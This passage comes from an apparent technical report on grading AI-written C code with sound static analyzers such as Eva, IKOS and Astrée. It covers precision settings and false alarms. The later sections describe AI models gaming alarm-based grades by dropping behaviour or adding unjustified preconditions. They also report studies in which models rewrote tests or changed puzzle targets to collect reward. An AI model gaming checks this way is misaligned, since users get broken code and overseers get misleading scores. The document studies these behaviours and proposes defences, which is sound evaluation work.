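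The ranking of two models can still change. In the invented comparison from the previous section, 80% of model A's programs and 65% of model B's were safe, but A scored 48% and B scored 55% because f was 40% for A and 15% for B. If a finer setting lowered f to 15% for A and left it unchanged for B, A's score would rise to 68% and pass B's, even though the programs were the same.

### Eva's precision level and what it sets

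Eva has one main dial, the option `-eva-precision`, which takes a value from 0 to 11. It has no effect of its own and only sets about a dozen other options. The default settings lie between levels 0 and 1, so that a first run is fast. A change in Frama-C's source code lists the values behind each level, including these:

| Level | States kept apart | Automatic loop unrolling, up to | Exact sets of integers, up to |
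|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 iterations | 8 values |
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 35 | 64 | 24 |
| 4 | 60 | 96 | 32 |
| 5 | 100 | 128 | 48 |
| 7 | 250 | 256 | 128 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 512 | 256 |

The second column is the option `-eva-slevel`. Where two paths through a program meet, Eva normally merges their states. This option sets a budget of states, and Eva keeps the paths separate until the budget runs out. Keeping them separate removes the false alarm at Cousot's division by `X - Y` from the first section, because the difference is −1 in one state and 1 in the other. The budget a program needs is hard to predict because loops and branches both use it up. Two nested loops of 5 and 10 iterations need a budget of 55. If a loop contains a branch, the number of paths can double at every iteration.

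A related option, `-eva-partition-history`, keeps the branches of the last few `if` statements apart throughout the program. It would also remove the alarm on the division by `X - Y`, but each increase in its value can double the analysis time, and level 5 leaves it off. Frama-C's *eva manual 33.0 Arsenic* describes an annotation, `split \cases`, that keeps the branches of a single `if` statement apart.

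Loop unrolling makes Eva analyze the iterations of a loop one at a time instead of computing one description that covers them all. Automatic unrolling applies only to simple loops whose number of iterations Eva can easily bound. For other loops, a user can write `//@ loop unroll 100;` above the loop. The number can be larger than needed without harm. If it is too small, the result is less precise but still correct.

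The last column matters for small ranges. Eva stores a few integers as an exact set, which can have gaps, and larger numbers of them as an interval. In Mattsen's program from the first section, `x` is `argc % 11`, which has 21 possible values from −10 to 10. Level 2 allows sets of up to 16 values, so Eva uses an interval, and the test `x != 0` doesn't narrow it. Level 3 allows 24, so Eva should be able to remove zero from the set and avoid the false alarm at the division.

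Higher levels also switch on more abstract domains. Level 5 adds four to the standard one. The `equality` domain records equalities between expressions, `symbolic-locations` records values of expressions such as `u[i]`, and `gauges` and `octagon` record relations between variables. Bühler and colleagues illustrate the second with a common pattern:

```c
if (u[i] < 8) {
    t[u[i]] = 2;      /* t has 10 elements */
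}
```

Without `symbolic-locations`, Eva cannot determine which element of `u` the test concerns, so it discards the result and raises an alarm at the write.

### Settings that change what a pass means

Some options reduce alarms by making Eva assume more. They matter when a grader runs Eva directly on a function that takes pointers, because Eva then has to make assumptions about the memory they point to. By default, it assumes that a pointer is either null or points to an array of two elements. If a grader ran Eva on `copy_positive` without a harness, Eva would raise alarms at the array accesses at every precision level. To reduce these alarms, the grader could set the context width to 100 elements and have Eva assume that the pointers are valid.

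Context depth also limits which linked structures Eva checks. Bühler and colleagues show that with a width and depth of 1 and valid pointers, Eva models a linked list of exactly three nodes, so a function that works on three nodes but fails on four would pass. A grader should treat these options like input ranges and set them from the task description.

By default, Eva analyzes the first call to a recursive function and relies on a specification for the recursive calls inside it. If there is no specification, Eva reports an error and generates one, which may be wrong. An option makes Eva follow recursive calls to a chosen depth. With a depth of 10, it fully analyzes `factorial(8)` but not `factorial(20)`. A run that relied on a generated specification should not count as clean, even if it ended with no alarms.

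### Settings in IKOS and Astrée

IKOS has no overall precision level. The README that Debian packages ranks eight numerical domains from fastest to most precise, starting with intervals, the default. Miné's difference-bound domain, which can express `j - i ≤ 0`, comes sixth, and a faster version that relates variables only within groups comes third. The README recommends starting with intervals and moving to more precise domains until the analysis takes too long.

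IKOS can also keep a separate result for each of a function's return codes, so the caller's test for success still affects the analysis. This helps with initialization functions like the one in NASA's example of imprecision. The option, `--partitioning=return`, is off by default. Models of library functions, like the stub for `fgets`, are a third way to remove warnings, and a grader can reuse them for every submission.

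Astrée takes options on the command line and directives inside the program. Some directives affect only precision. For example, `__ASTREE_partition_begin` makes Astrée analyze a stretch of code separately for each value of a chosen variable. Others, such as `__ASTREE_known_fact`, state facts that Astrée assumes without proof. Airbus engineers used it to state that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1. If such a fact were false, Astrée could miss an error, so a grader needs to track which kind of directive each program contains.

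### The copy loop under three settings

With intervals and widening, the analyzer finds no upper bound for `j` in the copy loop and raises the false alarm at `b[j]` described in the first section.

Unrolling removes the alarm without any new kind of description. The analyzer still uses intervals, but it keeps one for each iteration:

| Iteration | `i` | `j` at the write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | [0, 0] |
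| 2 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| 100 | 99 | [0, 99] |

After the hundredth iteration, `i` is 100, the loop test fails for every allowed `n`, and the analysis of the loop ends. The largest index is 99, the last position in `b`. In Eva, an annotation that unrolls 100 iterations is enough. Automatic unrolling at level 5 should also work because its limit is 128, but the limit of 96 at level 4 is too low.

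Delaying the widening step doesn't help, although it looks similar. IKOS has an option for the number of rounds it computes before widening. Setting this to 100 would slow the analysis and leave the warning in place, because the analyzer would still combine the values from all rounds. The first section's table shows that `j` has reached [0, 100] at the loop test after 100 rounds. IKOS can also run without widening, but it would then raise the bound on `j` by one per round towards the largest `int`, which is about two billion rounds away.

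A relational domain needs only a few passes, regardless of the array's size. Eva's `gauges` domain relates each variable to the number of iterations completed so far, k. It finds that `i` equals k and that `j` lies between 0 and k. Together these give `j ≤ i`, the relation that proved the write safe in the first section.

Octagons can express `j ≤ i`, but Bühler and colleagues explain that Eva's version relates two variables only if they occur in the same instruction. No instruction in the copy loop contains both `i` and `j`, so Eva's `octagon` domain would probably leave the alarm in place. A grader who knows only that a run used a relational domain cannot tell whether the alarm on this loop would appear.

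### The division, split on the sign of x

For the program that divides 1776 by `x` after testing `x != 0`, exact sets cannot help because `x` can take about four billion values. Intervals and the relational domains (difference bounds, octagons and polyhedra) cannot help either, because they describe shapes without holes and so cannot exclude zero while including −1 and 1. A grader who tried all eight IKOS domains would probably get the same warning each time.

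Splitting the analysis into two cases works:

```c
int x = readInput();
//@ split x > 0;
if (x != 0) {
    x = 1776 / x;
}
```

In the first case, `x` lies between 1 and the largest `int`. In the second, `x` lies between the smallest `int` and 0. Zero is at the end of that interval, so the test `x != 0` lowers the upper bound to −1. Eva analyzes the division once for each case, and neither interval contains zero.

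Eva's `sign` domain, which Maroneze switched on for Juliet, gives the same result without an annotation. But Bühler and colleagues describe it as rarely useful, and level 5 does not switch it on. A grader who relied on level 5 alone would probably mark down every program with this guard.

### How Airbus got from 467 alarms to none

*Astrée* (Delmas and Souyris, 2007) describes how Airbus engineers tuned an analyzer for a single control program, which had about 200,000 lines of preprocessed C and more than 10,000 global variables. A code generator produced most of the program. Each full analysis took about six hours on a PC with 16 GB of memory.

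Before the first run, the engineers rewrote some assembly code in C or removed it, wrote models for functions such as `sin`, gave a range for every input, and capped the number of main loop cycles. They also set Astrée to unroll inner loops up to 15 times. The run produced 467 alarms.

They then investigated the alarms one cause at a time. They traced each alarm backwards through the ranges Astrée had printed until they found one that had grown unnecessarily. They began with frequently used functions and with alarms early in the computation, since fixing these tends to remove later alarms. They copied the suspect code into a small program, gave its inputs the ranges from the full analysis, and experimented there because runs were much faster. When a change removed the alarm in the small program, they applied it to the full one.

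| Step | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| Widen intervals half as often | 327 |
| Analyze an interpolation function separately for each table position | 11 |
| Final result | 0 |

The first change required help from Astrée's developers. The program used one piece of code in many places, and for an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, Astrée calculated an output range about 200 times as wide. Where one use of this code fed into another, the range grew until Astrée reported a possible overflow. No existing option could prevent this. The developers found that Astrée was widening too often in this code and delivered a new version with an option to widen less often.

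For the second change, the engineers added a pair of directives that made Astrée analyse each position in a table separately. The interpolation function divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries of the table. In the example that Delmas and Souyris give, each entry is more than 1 above the previous one, so the difference is never zero. Astrée had merged all the positions, so it did not keep track of which entries were neighbours. The directives removed the alarms in this function and many that depended on its results, 316 in all.

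At least one of the last 11 alarms was real. The program reads two hardware inputs, checks that neither is below 25, and then reads them again to divide by their sum. The inputs may have changed since the check. If the engineers had dismissed the last few alarms after getting rid of 456 others, they would have missed this one.

Delmas and Souyris do not say how many working days this took, but the three runs with published counts alone needed about 18 hours of computing. Delmas and Souyris describe the user as a non-expert, but the user had support from Astrée's developers, and a second program also required their help. That program formats messages, and Astrée raised a false alarm about a value the program reads from a table. Directing Astrée to analyze 52 cases separately made the bounds much tighter, but the alarm remained until the developers improved how two of Astrée's domains exchange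 information.

This work was done on a fixed body of code, as was the three or four days of set-up by NIST's evaluators. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can make the analysis too imprecise again, and a grader receives a different program with every submission.

### When more precision gives more alarms

In simple cases, raising the precision removes false alarms and leaves real ones. Bühler and colleagues show this on the reference implementation of Skein, a cryptographic hash function. Eva's default settings give several alarms about memory that the program may read before setting it. Unrolling one loop of four iterations removes three of them. At precision level 3, only one alarm is left, and it remains at higher levels. It points to a real mistake in the test program, which requested a hash of 8 bits instead of 8 bytes and so printed seven bytes that had never been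 set. Compiling and running the test had not revealed the problem. With the mistake fixed, level 3 gives no alarms.

A less tidy case comes from coderapp's *Higher-precision options (`slevel` and `partition-history`) in Eva unexpectedly increases alarm count*, a page with an anonymous question and answer. The program is a small parser of 71 statements, adapted from one of Frama-C's case studies. The person asking ran Eva twice at precision level 5:

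| States kept apart | Branch history | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2 |

The second run has the higher value for both options, yet it raises two alarms for array accesses on one line. According to the answer, the branch history made Eva distinguish all the ways the parsing function can fail, although the rest of the program depends only on whether it succeeds. These distinctions used up the budget of 5,000 states, leaving none for the loop that prints the results. The answer recommends a budget of only 100 states, a single split annotation, and a setting that separates the parser's return values, which it says together run much faster than the level 5 settings.

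The source is weak, but it reproduces Eva's output, and its explanation is consistent with the manual, which describes the budget as unstable. Bühler and colleagues also warn that turning on another domain can cause new alarms.

Widening can have the same effect with no budget involved. An operation is monotone if a smaller input never leads to a larger output, and widening is not monotone. Take this loop, where `t` has three elements:

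```c
while (more()) {
    if (x == 1)
        x = 2;
}
t[x] = 0;
```

Suppose an imprecise analysis computes only that `x` lies in [0, 2] before the loop. The body produces no value outside this interval, so the loop analysis ends at once and proves the write safe. Now suppose a more precise analysis computes [0, 1]. The body can turn 1 into 2, so the upper bound grows. If the analyzer widens immediately, it replaces the upper bound with infinity. Narrowing cannot undo this, because `x` keeps its value in most passes and the infinite bound carries over from one pass to the next. The analyzer then raises a false alarm at the write, although it started with a tighter interval.

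Real tools delay widening by at least one round, which is enough for a loop this small, but the same thing can happen in longer loops. Delmas and Souyris mention that because Astrée's operators are not monotone, an alarm on the full program can be missing from the small extract, though they say this hardly ever happens.

More precision can also keep an analysis from finishing in time. Suppose analyzing a program takes one minute at the basic setting and the grader allows ten. If each step of branch history doubles the time, a history of 3 takes eight minutes and a history of 4 takes sixteen. The program might pass at 3, but at 4 the analysis times out and the program fails the zero-alarm grade. A higher setting can lower a model's pass rate this way, especially if the model writes long programs with many branches.

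A grader can avoid both problems by running several settings and accepting a program if any run completes without an alarm. A clean run is a proof, even if another setting raises alarms. In the parser example, the first run proves that the second run's two alarms are false, provided both runs made the same assumptions.

The same reasoning applies to single sites. Suppose one run flags only site 1 and another flags only site 2. Each run cleared the other's site on the assumption that its own flagged site did not fail first. The program is still safe, because any execution that failed would have a first failing site. Both runs cover the execution up to that site, since nothing has failed before it, and one of them has proved that the site cannot fail. A grader can therefore subtract the sites that any completed run has cleared. NIST, which was looking for missed bugs, did the opposite when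 it combined its four Frama-C runs.

### Fixed settings or tuned settings

The simplest policy is to use the same settings for every submission. Anyone with the same tool can repeat it, but it does not give all models the same false-alarm rate. For example, if one model tends to write loops of 100 iterations and another writes loops of 50, automatic unrolling at level 4 covers only the second model's loops, while level 5 covers both. A grader who tries several levels and then chooses one can therefore influence the ranking without meaning to. To avoid this, the grader needs to choose the settings before seeing any scores or publish the scores for several settings.

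As a compromise, the grader can tune the settings once for each task. The task description usually gives the size of the inputs, so the grader can set the input ranges, the unrolling limit and the library models before any submission arrives. If this takes half an hour per task, 100 tasks take about 50 hours. The analyzer then uses the same settings for every AI model's code on a given task. The grader must not check the settings against one model's solutions, because the settings would then suit that model's habits. It is safer to use a mixture of human-written and AI-written solutions that will not be scored. Tuning per task also has to rely mostly on command-line options, since directives are tied to particular lines of code, which differ between submissions.

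Tuning the analyzer for each submission, as in the Airbus procedure, gives the fewest false alarms. In the invented comparison, 387 of the 800 programs had alarms, and at half an hour each they would take one person nearly five weeks. Tuning is also hard to do fairly. Because the tools are sound, extra work can't make an unsafe program pass, but it can make a safe one pass, so a model can score higher if the engineer spends more time on its programs. Two engineers would also produce different scores.

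A fixed sequence of settings removes the engineer from this process. The grader runs every program at level 1, then reruns those with alarms at level 3, then level 5, and so on until a run is clean or time runs out. Each program gets the precision it needs under the same rule. This automates what the IKOS README recommends. Each program needs a total time limit, and a result close to the limit may differ on a slower computer.

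When a person or a language model writes annotations for an individual program, the grader should count an alarm for every annotation that Eva uses but has not proved. Otherwise a model could pass any program by asserting that it is safe. Bühler and colleagues give an example in which a user adds a loop invariant that clears an out-of-bounds alarm, but Eva cannot prove the invariant, so an unproven claim has replaced the alarm.

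### What a score has to report

Nobody can repeat or interpret an alarm-based score without knowing the set-up behind it. A report should give at least the following:

- The exact version of the tool. The same precision level does not mean the same thing in every version of Eva. The source code change that lists the levels also halved the number of states at level 7, from 500 to 250, and at level 11, from 10,000 to 5,000. In *Reverts a fix of a precision bug on -eva-partition-history*, Frama-C's developers explain that they withdrew a correct fix because it changed the results on some case studies too much.
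- Every option that affected the analysis, including those a precision level set automatically. Eva prints this list at the start of a run. A 2019 message on the Frama-C mailing list reproduces it for level 0, where the extra domains were all off. Publishing the log is more reliable than publishing the level.
- The harness, with its entry point and input ranges, and the target machine. If Eva generated its own inputs, the context width and depth belong here too.
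- The stubs and specifications, and the functions that had neither. Bühler and colleagues recommend making Eva treat a missing specification as an error, because the specification it guesses may be wrong.
- The time and memory limits, the type of computer, and how many of each model's programs reached a limit. Without this last number, a reader can't tell a model that drew many alarms from one whose programs took too long to analyze.
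- Any annotations that the grader added to the submissions, with the number that the tool failed to prove.

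## Does grading by alarms reward code written to suit the analyzer?

Grading by alarms does reward code written to suit the analyzer, since two programs that behave identically can get different grades. This is harmless if the model removes an alarm by repairing a real error or rearranging safe code, but harmful if the model drops part of the task or assumes that the difficult inputs never occur.

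### Four ways to respond to an alarm

Suppose a program divides 1776 by `x` without checking `x` first. The program fails when `x` is 0, so the alarm is real. The usual fix gives the program from the first section:

```c
int x = readInput();
if (x != 0) {
    x = 1776 / x;
}
```

The program is now safe, but an interval analyzer raises the same alarm because its interval for `x` still contains zero. A grade that requires zero alarms therefore gives the fix no credit.

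An equivalent rewrite computes the same results and clears the alarm:

```c
if (x > 0) {
    x = 1776 / x;
} else if (x < 0) {
    x = 1776 / x;
}
```

The interval for `x` starts at 1 in one branch and ends at −1 in the other, so neither contains zero.

A shorter edit clears the alarm by changing what the program does:

```c
if (x > 0) {
    x = 1776 / x;
}
```

If `x` is −3, the program with the usual fix computes −592, while this one leaves `x` at −3. The analyzer correctly reports that the division is safe.

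A model can also leave the division unguarded and add an assumption, for example as an ACSL precondition:

```c
/*@ requires x > 0; */
int quotient(int x) { return 1776 / x; }
```

WP assumes the precondition when it proves the function and requires a proof of the precondition at every call. A grader who analyzes the function on its own has no calls to check. A stub for `readInput` that returns only numbers from 1 to 1,000 would have the same effect.

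| Response | Alarm with intervals | Result for `x` = −3 | Result for `x` = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fix, `x != 0` | yes | −592 | 0 |
| Equivalent rewrite, two branches | no | −592 | 0 |
| Changed behaviour, `x > 0` | no | −3 | 0 |
| Added assumption, `requires x > 0` | no | −592 | division by zero |

The zero-alarm grade fails the usual fix and passes the other three, although two of those go wrong on inputs that `readInput` can return.

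The copy loop gives similar results. A real error there would be the loop test `i <= n`, which reads `a[100]` when `n` is 100. Correcting it to `i < n` removes the real alarm at the read but leaves the false one at `b[j]`. An equivalent rewrite adds a redundant check before the write:

```c
if (a[i] > 0 && j < 100) {
```

The new condition is always true, but it gives the interval analysis the bound it lacked. The same edit to the temperature program would change its zero-alarm grade from fail to pass, raise its proven-site share from 95% to 100%, and lower its alarm density from 59 to 0.

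The analyzer also reports no alarms with 50 in place of 100, but the function then drops every positive element after the fiftieth. A narrower harness can clear the alarm without changing the function. Passing at most 10 elements should be enough for Eva, which unrolls a loop that short even at precision level 1.

Some assumptions are necessary. The copy loop, for example, is safe only if `n` is at most 100, and someone has to state that. An assumption is harmful when it excludes inputs the task allows, and a change of behaviour is harmful when it alters a result the task requires.

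### Should the code change, or the analyzer?

Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* proposes ten rules for safety-critical C code, which developers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were trying out when he wrote it. The last rule requires developers to check all code every day with at least one static analyzer, preferably several, and to get no warnings. Even when a warning is wrong, the developer should rewrite the code that caused it until the code is "more trivially valid". Holzmann's reason is that many developers have dismissed a warning as false and realized much later that it was correct.

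He also says that the best analyzers are selective and accurate, so he is assuming few false alarms. Sound analyzers can raise far more of them. The early version of Astrée would have required 1,200 rewrites of a program with no known runtime errors, and each rewrite could have introduced a mistake.

Astrée's designers therefore refined the analyzer and left the code alone. Airbus has a similar policy. Delmas and Souyris write that a more precise analysis should remove every false alarm and, where it can't, the user should prove that the error can't occur in the program's real environment. They don't list rewriting the code as an option. A code generator wrote most of their program, so its next run would probably have erased any manual correction.

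A grader's situation differs somewhat from both. AI-written code is new, so it has no service record to protect, and a model can rewrite a function in seconds. The grader also can't refine the tool for every program. These conditions favour Holzmann's rule, but he wrote it for developers who know what the code is for and whose projects also test it. A model rewriting code to reduce its alarm count may have no incentive to preserve the code's behaviour.

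### When is analyzable code also better code?

Several of Holzmann's rules help readers as much as tools. For example, every loop should have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily prove, functions should be no longer than about 60 lines, and variables should have the smallest possible scope. Another rule says that each function should check its own parameters. In the copy loop, that means two lines at the top:

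```c
if (n < 0 || n > 100)
    return -1;
```

These lines replace an assumption about the caller with a check. The analyzer can now prove the read of `a[i]` safe for every `n`, and a caller that passes 200 gets an error code instead of causing a read past the end. A reader also learns the limit from the code. Holzmann admits that developers possibly break this rule more often than any other, and that this makes it somewhat suspect as a general rule.

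Other rules suit flight software better than ordinary programs. One forbids allocating memory after initialization, so a program that reads a file of unknown length has to set a maximum and reject longer files. Another forbids function pointers, which rules out `qsort`, the standard C sorting function, because the caller passes it a pointer to a comparison function. A model that followed this rule would have to write its own sort, which would add sites and chances to make a mistake.

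The rewrites of the two example programs are not clearly better for a reader. The two-branch division repeats the same statement, and someone who later changes 1776 in one branch may forget the other. The redundant check on `j` adds a comparison to each copy, and no test can reach the case where the check fails.

The bigger problem with that check is that it can hide a later mistake. Suppose a developer changes the loop to copy each positive element twice and repeats the check before each write. When `b` is full, the function silently drops the remaining elements and returns as usual. Holzmann requires a failed assertion to trigger an explicit recovery action, such as returning an error. Here, that would be a separate statement before the write:

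```c
if (j >= 100)
    return -1;
```

This clears the alarm just as well, and the caller finds out that something went wrong.

Holzmann also disallows any assertion that a tool can prove will never fail, so that developers can't meet his minimum of two assertions per function with trivial ones. His rule therefore allows this check under interval analysis, which can't prove that `j` stays below 100. Eva's `gauges` domain can probably prove it, and then the check breaks the rule. So code that a model has adapted to a coarse analyzer may contain checks that a more precise one can prove unnecessary.

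The position of the check matters too. If `j < 100` is next to `a[i] > 0`, the analyzer no longer raises an alarm on the write, but its upper bound for the returned `j` may still be the largest `int`. Narrowing can't recover the bound because iterations that skip an element leave `j` unchanged. A caller that uses the result as an array index could then get a new false alarm. If the check is in the loop test, as `i < n && j < 100`, narrowing can lower the upper bound to 100. The two versions behave identically, and only someone who knows how widening works would have a reason to prefer one.

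The loop invariant from the second section avoids these costs because it lets WP prove the write safe without changing the code that runs.

### What models do with an alarm report

In *Specify What?*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024) asked GPT-4 to write ACSL specifications for 55 C programs from the test suite of PathCrawler, a tool that generates test inputs. They gave the model the code alone, the code with PathCrawler's test cases, or the code with Eva's report on the program, and generated three specifications for each program and prompt. With Eva's report, the model often turned the alarms into preconditions that excluded the failing inputs.

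In one program, a function doubles `x`, subtracts `y`, and uses the result to calculate an index into the array `tab`. Eva warned that both calculations could overflow and that a write to `tab[2]` was out of bounds. GPT-4 responded with a contract that limited `x` to half the range of an `int`, required `tab` to have at least three valid elements, and put an upper limit on `y`.

The contract still allows an out-of-bounds write. The function later writes to `tab[2 + 2x − y]`. If `x` is 5, `y` is 0 and the array has five elements, all the preconditions hold, but the write goes to `tab[12]`. Eva hadn't warned about this write because it had stopped analyzing the path at `tab[2]`, after reaching only 4 of the 14 statements. Eva probably treated the write to `tab[2]` as certain to fail because of its default limit of two elements per pointer, so the model was responding in part to one of Eva's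 settings.

Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When they added Eva's report, only the number of preconditions clearly increased. Both papers describe "tunnel vision", in which the model concentrates on the report and neglects the program's purpose.

In one example, a function takes three side lengths and classifies the triangle. Without Eva's report, the specification stated which sides lead to each of the four possible results. With the report, it required that no sum of two sides overflow and guaranteed only that the result would be 1, 2, 3 or 4. A function that always returned 4 would meet that specification. The preconditions also excluded inputs that the code could easily have handled by writing `(long long)i + j <= k`, which does the addition in a wider type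 and so cannot overflow on ordinary machines.

These experiments do not show that a model prefers assumptions to repairs, because it was prompted to add annotations and leave the C code alone. A precondition was the most direct response available, and often a reasonable one, because Eva had analyzed functions with arbitrary inputs. Granberry and colleagues judged the specifications by reading them, and they warn in the later paper that their earlier results may have influenced their reading.

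The later paper also tested DeepSeek-R1 on programs with deliberate bugs. The model noticed the bug in 47 of 60 attempts on a set of basic programs, but in the reasoning that Granberry and colleagues examined, it said it would follow the code as written. One palindrome checker wrongly compared the first character with the string's terminating zero, and the model wrote a specification to match. The specifications improved when the prompt mentioned that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour. A grader who asks a model for annotations should therefore tell it what to do about errors in the code.

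A proof can succeed even when its assumptions are too strong. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a function that adds two numbers from a buffer and stores the sum through a second pointer. The function returns an error code if the buffer is too short or a pointer is null. A language model wrote a contract that required a positive length and a non-null buffer, which excluded calls that the function handles correctly. Frama-C still reported a full proof.

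A missing assumption can also be a problem. For the same function, another tool produced a contract that did not require the two memory areas to be separate, and it too was fully proved. If the buffer holds 3 and 5 and the caller asks for the sum to be stored in place of the 5, the function overwrites the 5 with 3, adds that 3 to itself, and stores 6 instead of 8.

AutoFraming works out from the program's structure which memory a function may change, which inputs affect the new values, and which memory areas must not overlap. It gives these to the model as fixed clauses of the contract and asks it to write the rest. The model can revise the contract in response to feedback from WP and Eva, but the system rejects any revision that deletes or weakens the fixed clauses. Each revision must also allow at least one new condition to be proved without losing any that were already proved.

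Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Zhou and colleagues produced error-free memory clauses for 78 of 84 functions from real software. When they removed the step that turns the program analysis into fixed clauses, the number fell to 54. In some of the failures, the model had weakened the requirement that memory areas be separate.

The ban covers only these memory clauses, so a model could still add a precondition such as `len > 0`. The rule that each revision must prove something new could encourage this, since a stronger precondition often makes other conditions easier to prove. EVIDENT, which prepares harnesses for Eva, goes further and bans its model from narrowing the inputs.

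### What happens when alarms become the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A sound analyzer limits the damage. If its assumptions are fair and it has no bugs, a model can't get an unsafe program past it, however hard the model optimizes for a clean report. But the analyzer measures only safety, and the user also wants code that does its job.

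Suppose a model writes the guarded division in one of three ways. In 60% of attempts it uses `x != 0`, which is correct but draws an alarm. In 30% it uses two branches, which is correct and draws no alarm. In the other 10% it uses `x > 0`, which draws no alarm but is wrong for negative numbers. The model makes several attempts at each task and submits the first that draws no alarm, or the last if they all draw alarms.

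| Attempts per task | Submissions with no alarm | Submissions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 4 | 87% | 78% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% |

All the programs are safe, so the rising score reflects no gain in safety, while a growing share of the submissions are wrong. A quarter of the clean attempts are wrong, and stronger selection gives them more weight. Training a model on its own clean programs would push it in the same direction. If each submission also had to pass a test with a negative number, 94% of tasks would still end with a clean program after eight attempts, and nearly all submissions would be correct.

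Selection also favours programs that do less, because every feature left out removes sites that could draw a false alarm.

It isn't clear that anyone has trained a model with a sound analyzer's alarms as the reward. Two studies from 2026 used simpler Python checkers. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, one of which is based on the score from pylint, a tool that checks style and looks for likely errors. The study includes it because a syntax check gives only a yes or no, while pylint gives a graded score for qualities that often accompany correct code. As the example above shows, a link like this can weaken once a model trains on the score.

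*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses Bandit, which flags risky patterns such as weak cryptography. The paper's reward is based on tests and is reduced when code that passes them has serious Bandit findings. This design is also safer for alarm-based training, because a model that removes behaviour to avoid alarms loses credit on the tests. Neither tool tries to prove the absence of errors, so these studies can't show how a model would adapt to Eva or IKOS.

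*SpecRL* (2026) is closer because it involves proof. It trains models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. With feedback from the verifier alone, a weak specification could pass even though it allowed results that the program never produces. For example, it might promise only that a triangle function returns a number from 1 to 4. *SpecRL* therefore also rewards specifications for rejecting examples of such results. This improved both the specifications and the rate of successful proofs compared with ordinary fine-tuning, across four model sizes.

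The clearest evidence of what a model does with a flawed reward comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which did not use an analyzer. Models were given number puzzles in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and they could edit both the file that held the puzzle and the file that held the test. The reward depended on passing the test, while a separate check, hidden from the models, showed whether they had solved the original puzzle.

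Of eight models trained directly on this reward, two learned to cheat. Other models learned to cheat when they were first trained on 15,599 example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its final answers, almost always by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which had not seen the examples, cheated in 61% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. As cheating rose, the share of puzzles the models really solved fell. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even after training on the examples.

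Changing the target is like narrowing the input range, and rewriting the test is like editing the harness. The puzzles differ a lot from C programs, and these models are small by current standards, so the rates don't carry over. But the experiment suggests that a grader shouldn't let a model write any file that the model's score depends on.

### Checks that expose the harmful responses

Behavioural tests catch changes in a program's behaviour, which analyzers do not report. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for code generation on running the code whenever its output can be judged. It also describes a method that counts a secondary quality signal only when the code runs successfully. A grader could likewise give credit for a report with no alarms only if the program passes its tests.

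The tests have to exercise the behaviour that a model might drop. With random 32-bit inputs, each test has about a 50% chance of exposing the `x > 0` version, so ten tests would miss it about once in a thousand times. For the copy loop with `j < 50`, about 46% of tests would expose the error if they used arrays of 100 elements, each equally likely to be positive or negative, but arrays of 50 elements or fewer would never expose it. Some tests should therefore use the largest inputs that the task allows, and the model shouldn't see all the tests in advance.

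If the model revises a program in response to alarms, the grader can also compare the two versions, which should agree on every input for which the first ran without an error. A real fix passes this comparison because it changes the result only where the original failed. The two-branch division and the redundant check on `j` also pass. If the original ran without an error but returned wrong results on some inputs, a legitimate correction will show up as a difference that someone has to review.

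Tests may miss an assumption that the model added, because they may use only the inputs that the model kept, so added assumptions need a different check. The grader should write the harness, input ranges and stubs from the task description, keep them where the model can't edit them, and restore them from a clean copy before each run. Preconditions in the submitted code, and directives that state facts without proof, should not narrow the grader's inputs. The grader can remove them or require a proof that they hold for every input the harness allows. It should also check coverage, so that code can't get a clean report by exiting early.

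A second analyzer can reveal code that suits only one tool. If a model's pass rate rises from 40% to 70% under the analyzer used in its training but stays at 40% under another, most of the gain probably comes from adapting to the first analyzer. The grader should keep the second analyzer out of training, or the model may adapt to both. The second analyzer won't flag the `x > 0` version or the copy loop that stops at 50, because both are safe and a sound tool is right to pass them.

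A second tool also guards against bugs in the first. Eva used to miss a signed overflow in the remainder operation, and a model trained against such a version could learn to write code that exploits the bug. Requiring a clean run from both Eva and IKOS would make this much harder, but it would also reject more safe programs, because each tool raises false alarms of its own. Scoring with one tool and running the other on a sample of the programs that pass would take less compute.

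## How can false alarms be told from real errors, and the score corrected?

An input that makes the program fail proves that an alarm is real, and a proof that no allowed input can make it fail shows that the alarm is false. A person or language model reading the code can suggest an answer, but their judgment isn't proof. Proving every alarm real or false would take weeks, but a grader can do this for a random sample of each model's flagged programs and use the result to correct the score.

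### What each kind of evidence establishes

Suppose the copy loop has the faulty test `i <= n`, so `n = 100` is a failing input. The program may keep running after the bad read, so the grader should run it with a checker such as E-ACSL to detect the read. The task must also allow the input. If the task limits `n` to 100, a failure at 200 does not count.

A search that finds no failing input doesn't prove that an alarm is false. Suppose a program fails only when `n` is 100. If each test picks `n` at random between 0 and 100, it has about a 1% chance of triggering the error, and a run of 100 tests misses it 37% of the time.

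To show that an alarm is false, the grader needs either a clean run at another precision setting or a WP proof, under the same harness and stubs. A failed proof is not evidence of an error.

It makes sense to look for failing inputs first, because one is enough to show that a program is unsafe, however many other alarms it has. To show that a program is safe, the grader must rule out every alarm.

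Human reviewers can mistake real errors for false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes a warning in an Android audio driver that reviewers had wrongly dismissed. The driver rejects a value above 16, then uses it as a loop bound for writes to a 16-element array, so the writes look safe. But the value is a 64-bit `long`, and the driver copies it into a 32-bit `int` after the check. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is below 16, but it becomes 17 in the copy, so the loop writes one element past the end of the array. An earlier filter based on a language model had also missed the bug.

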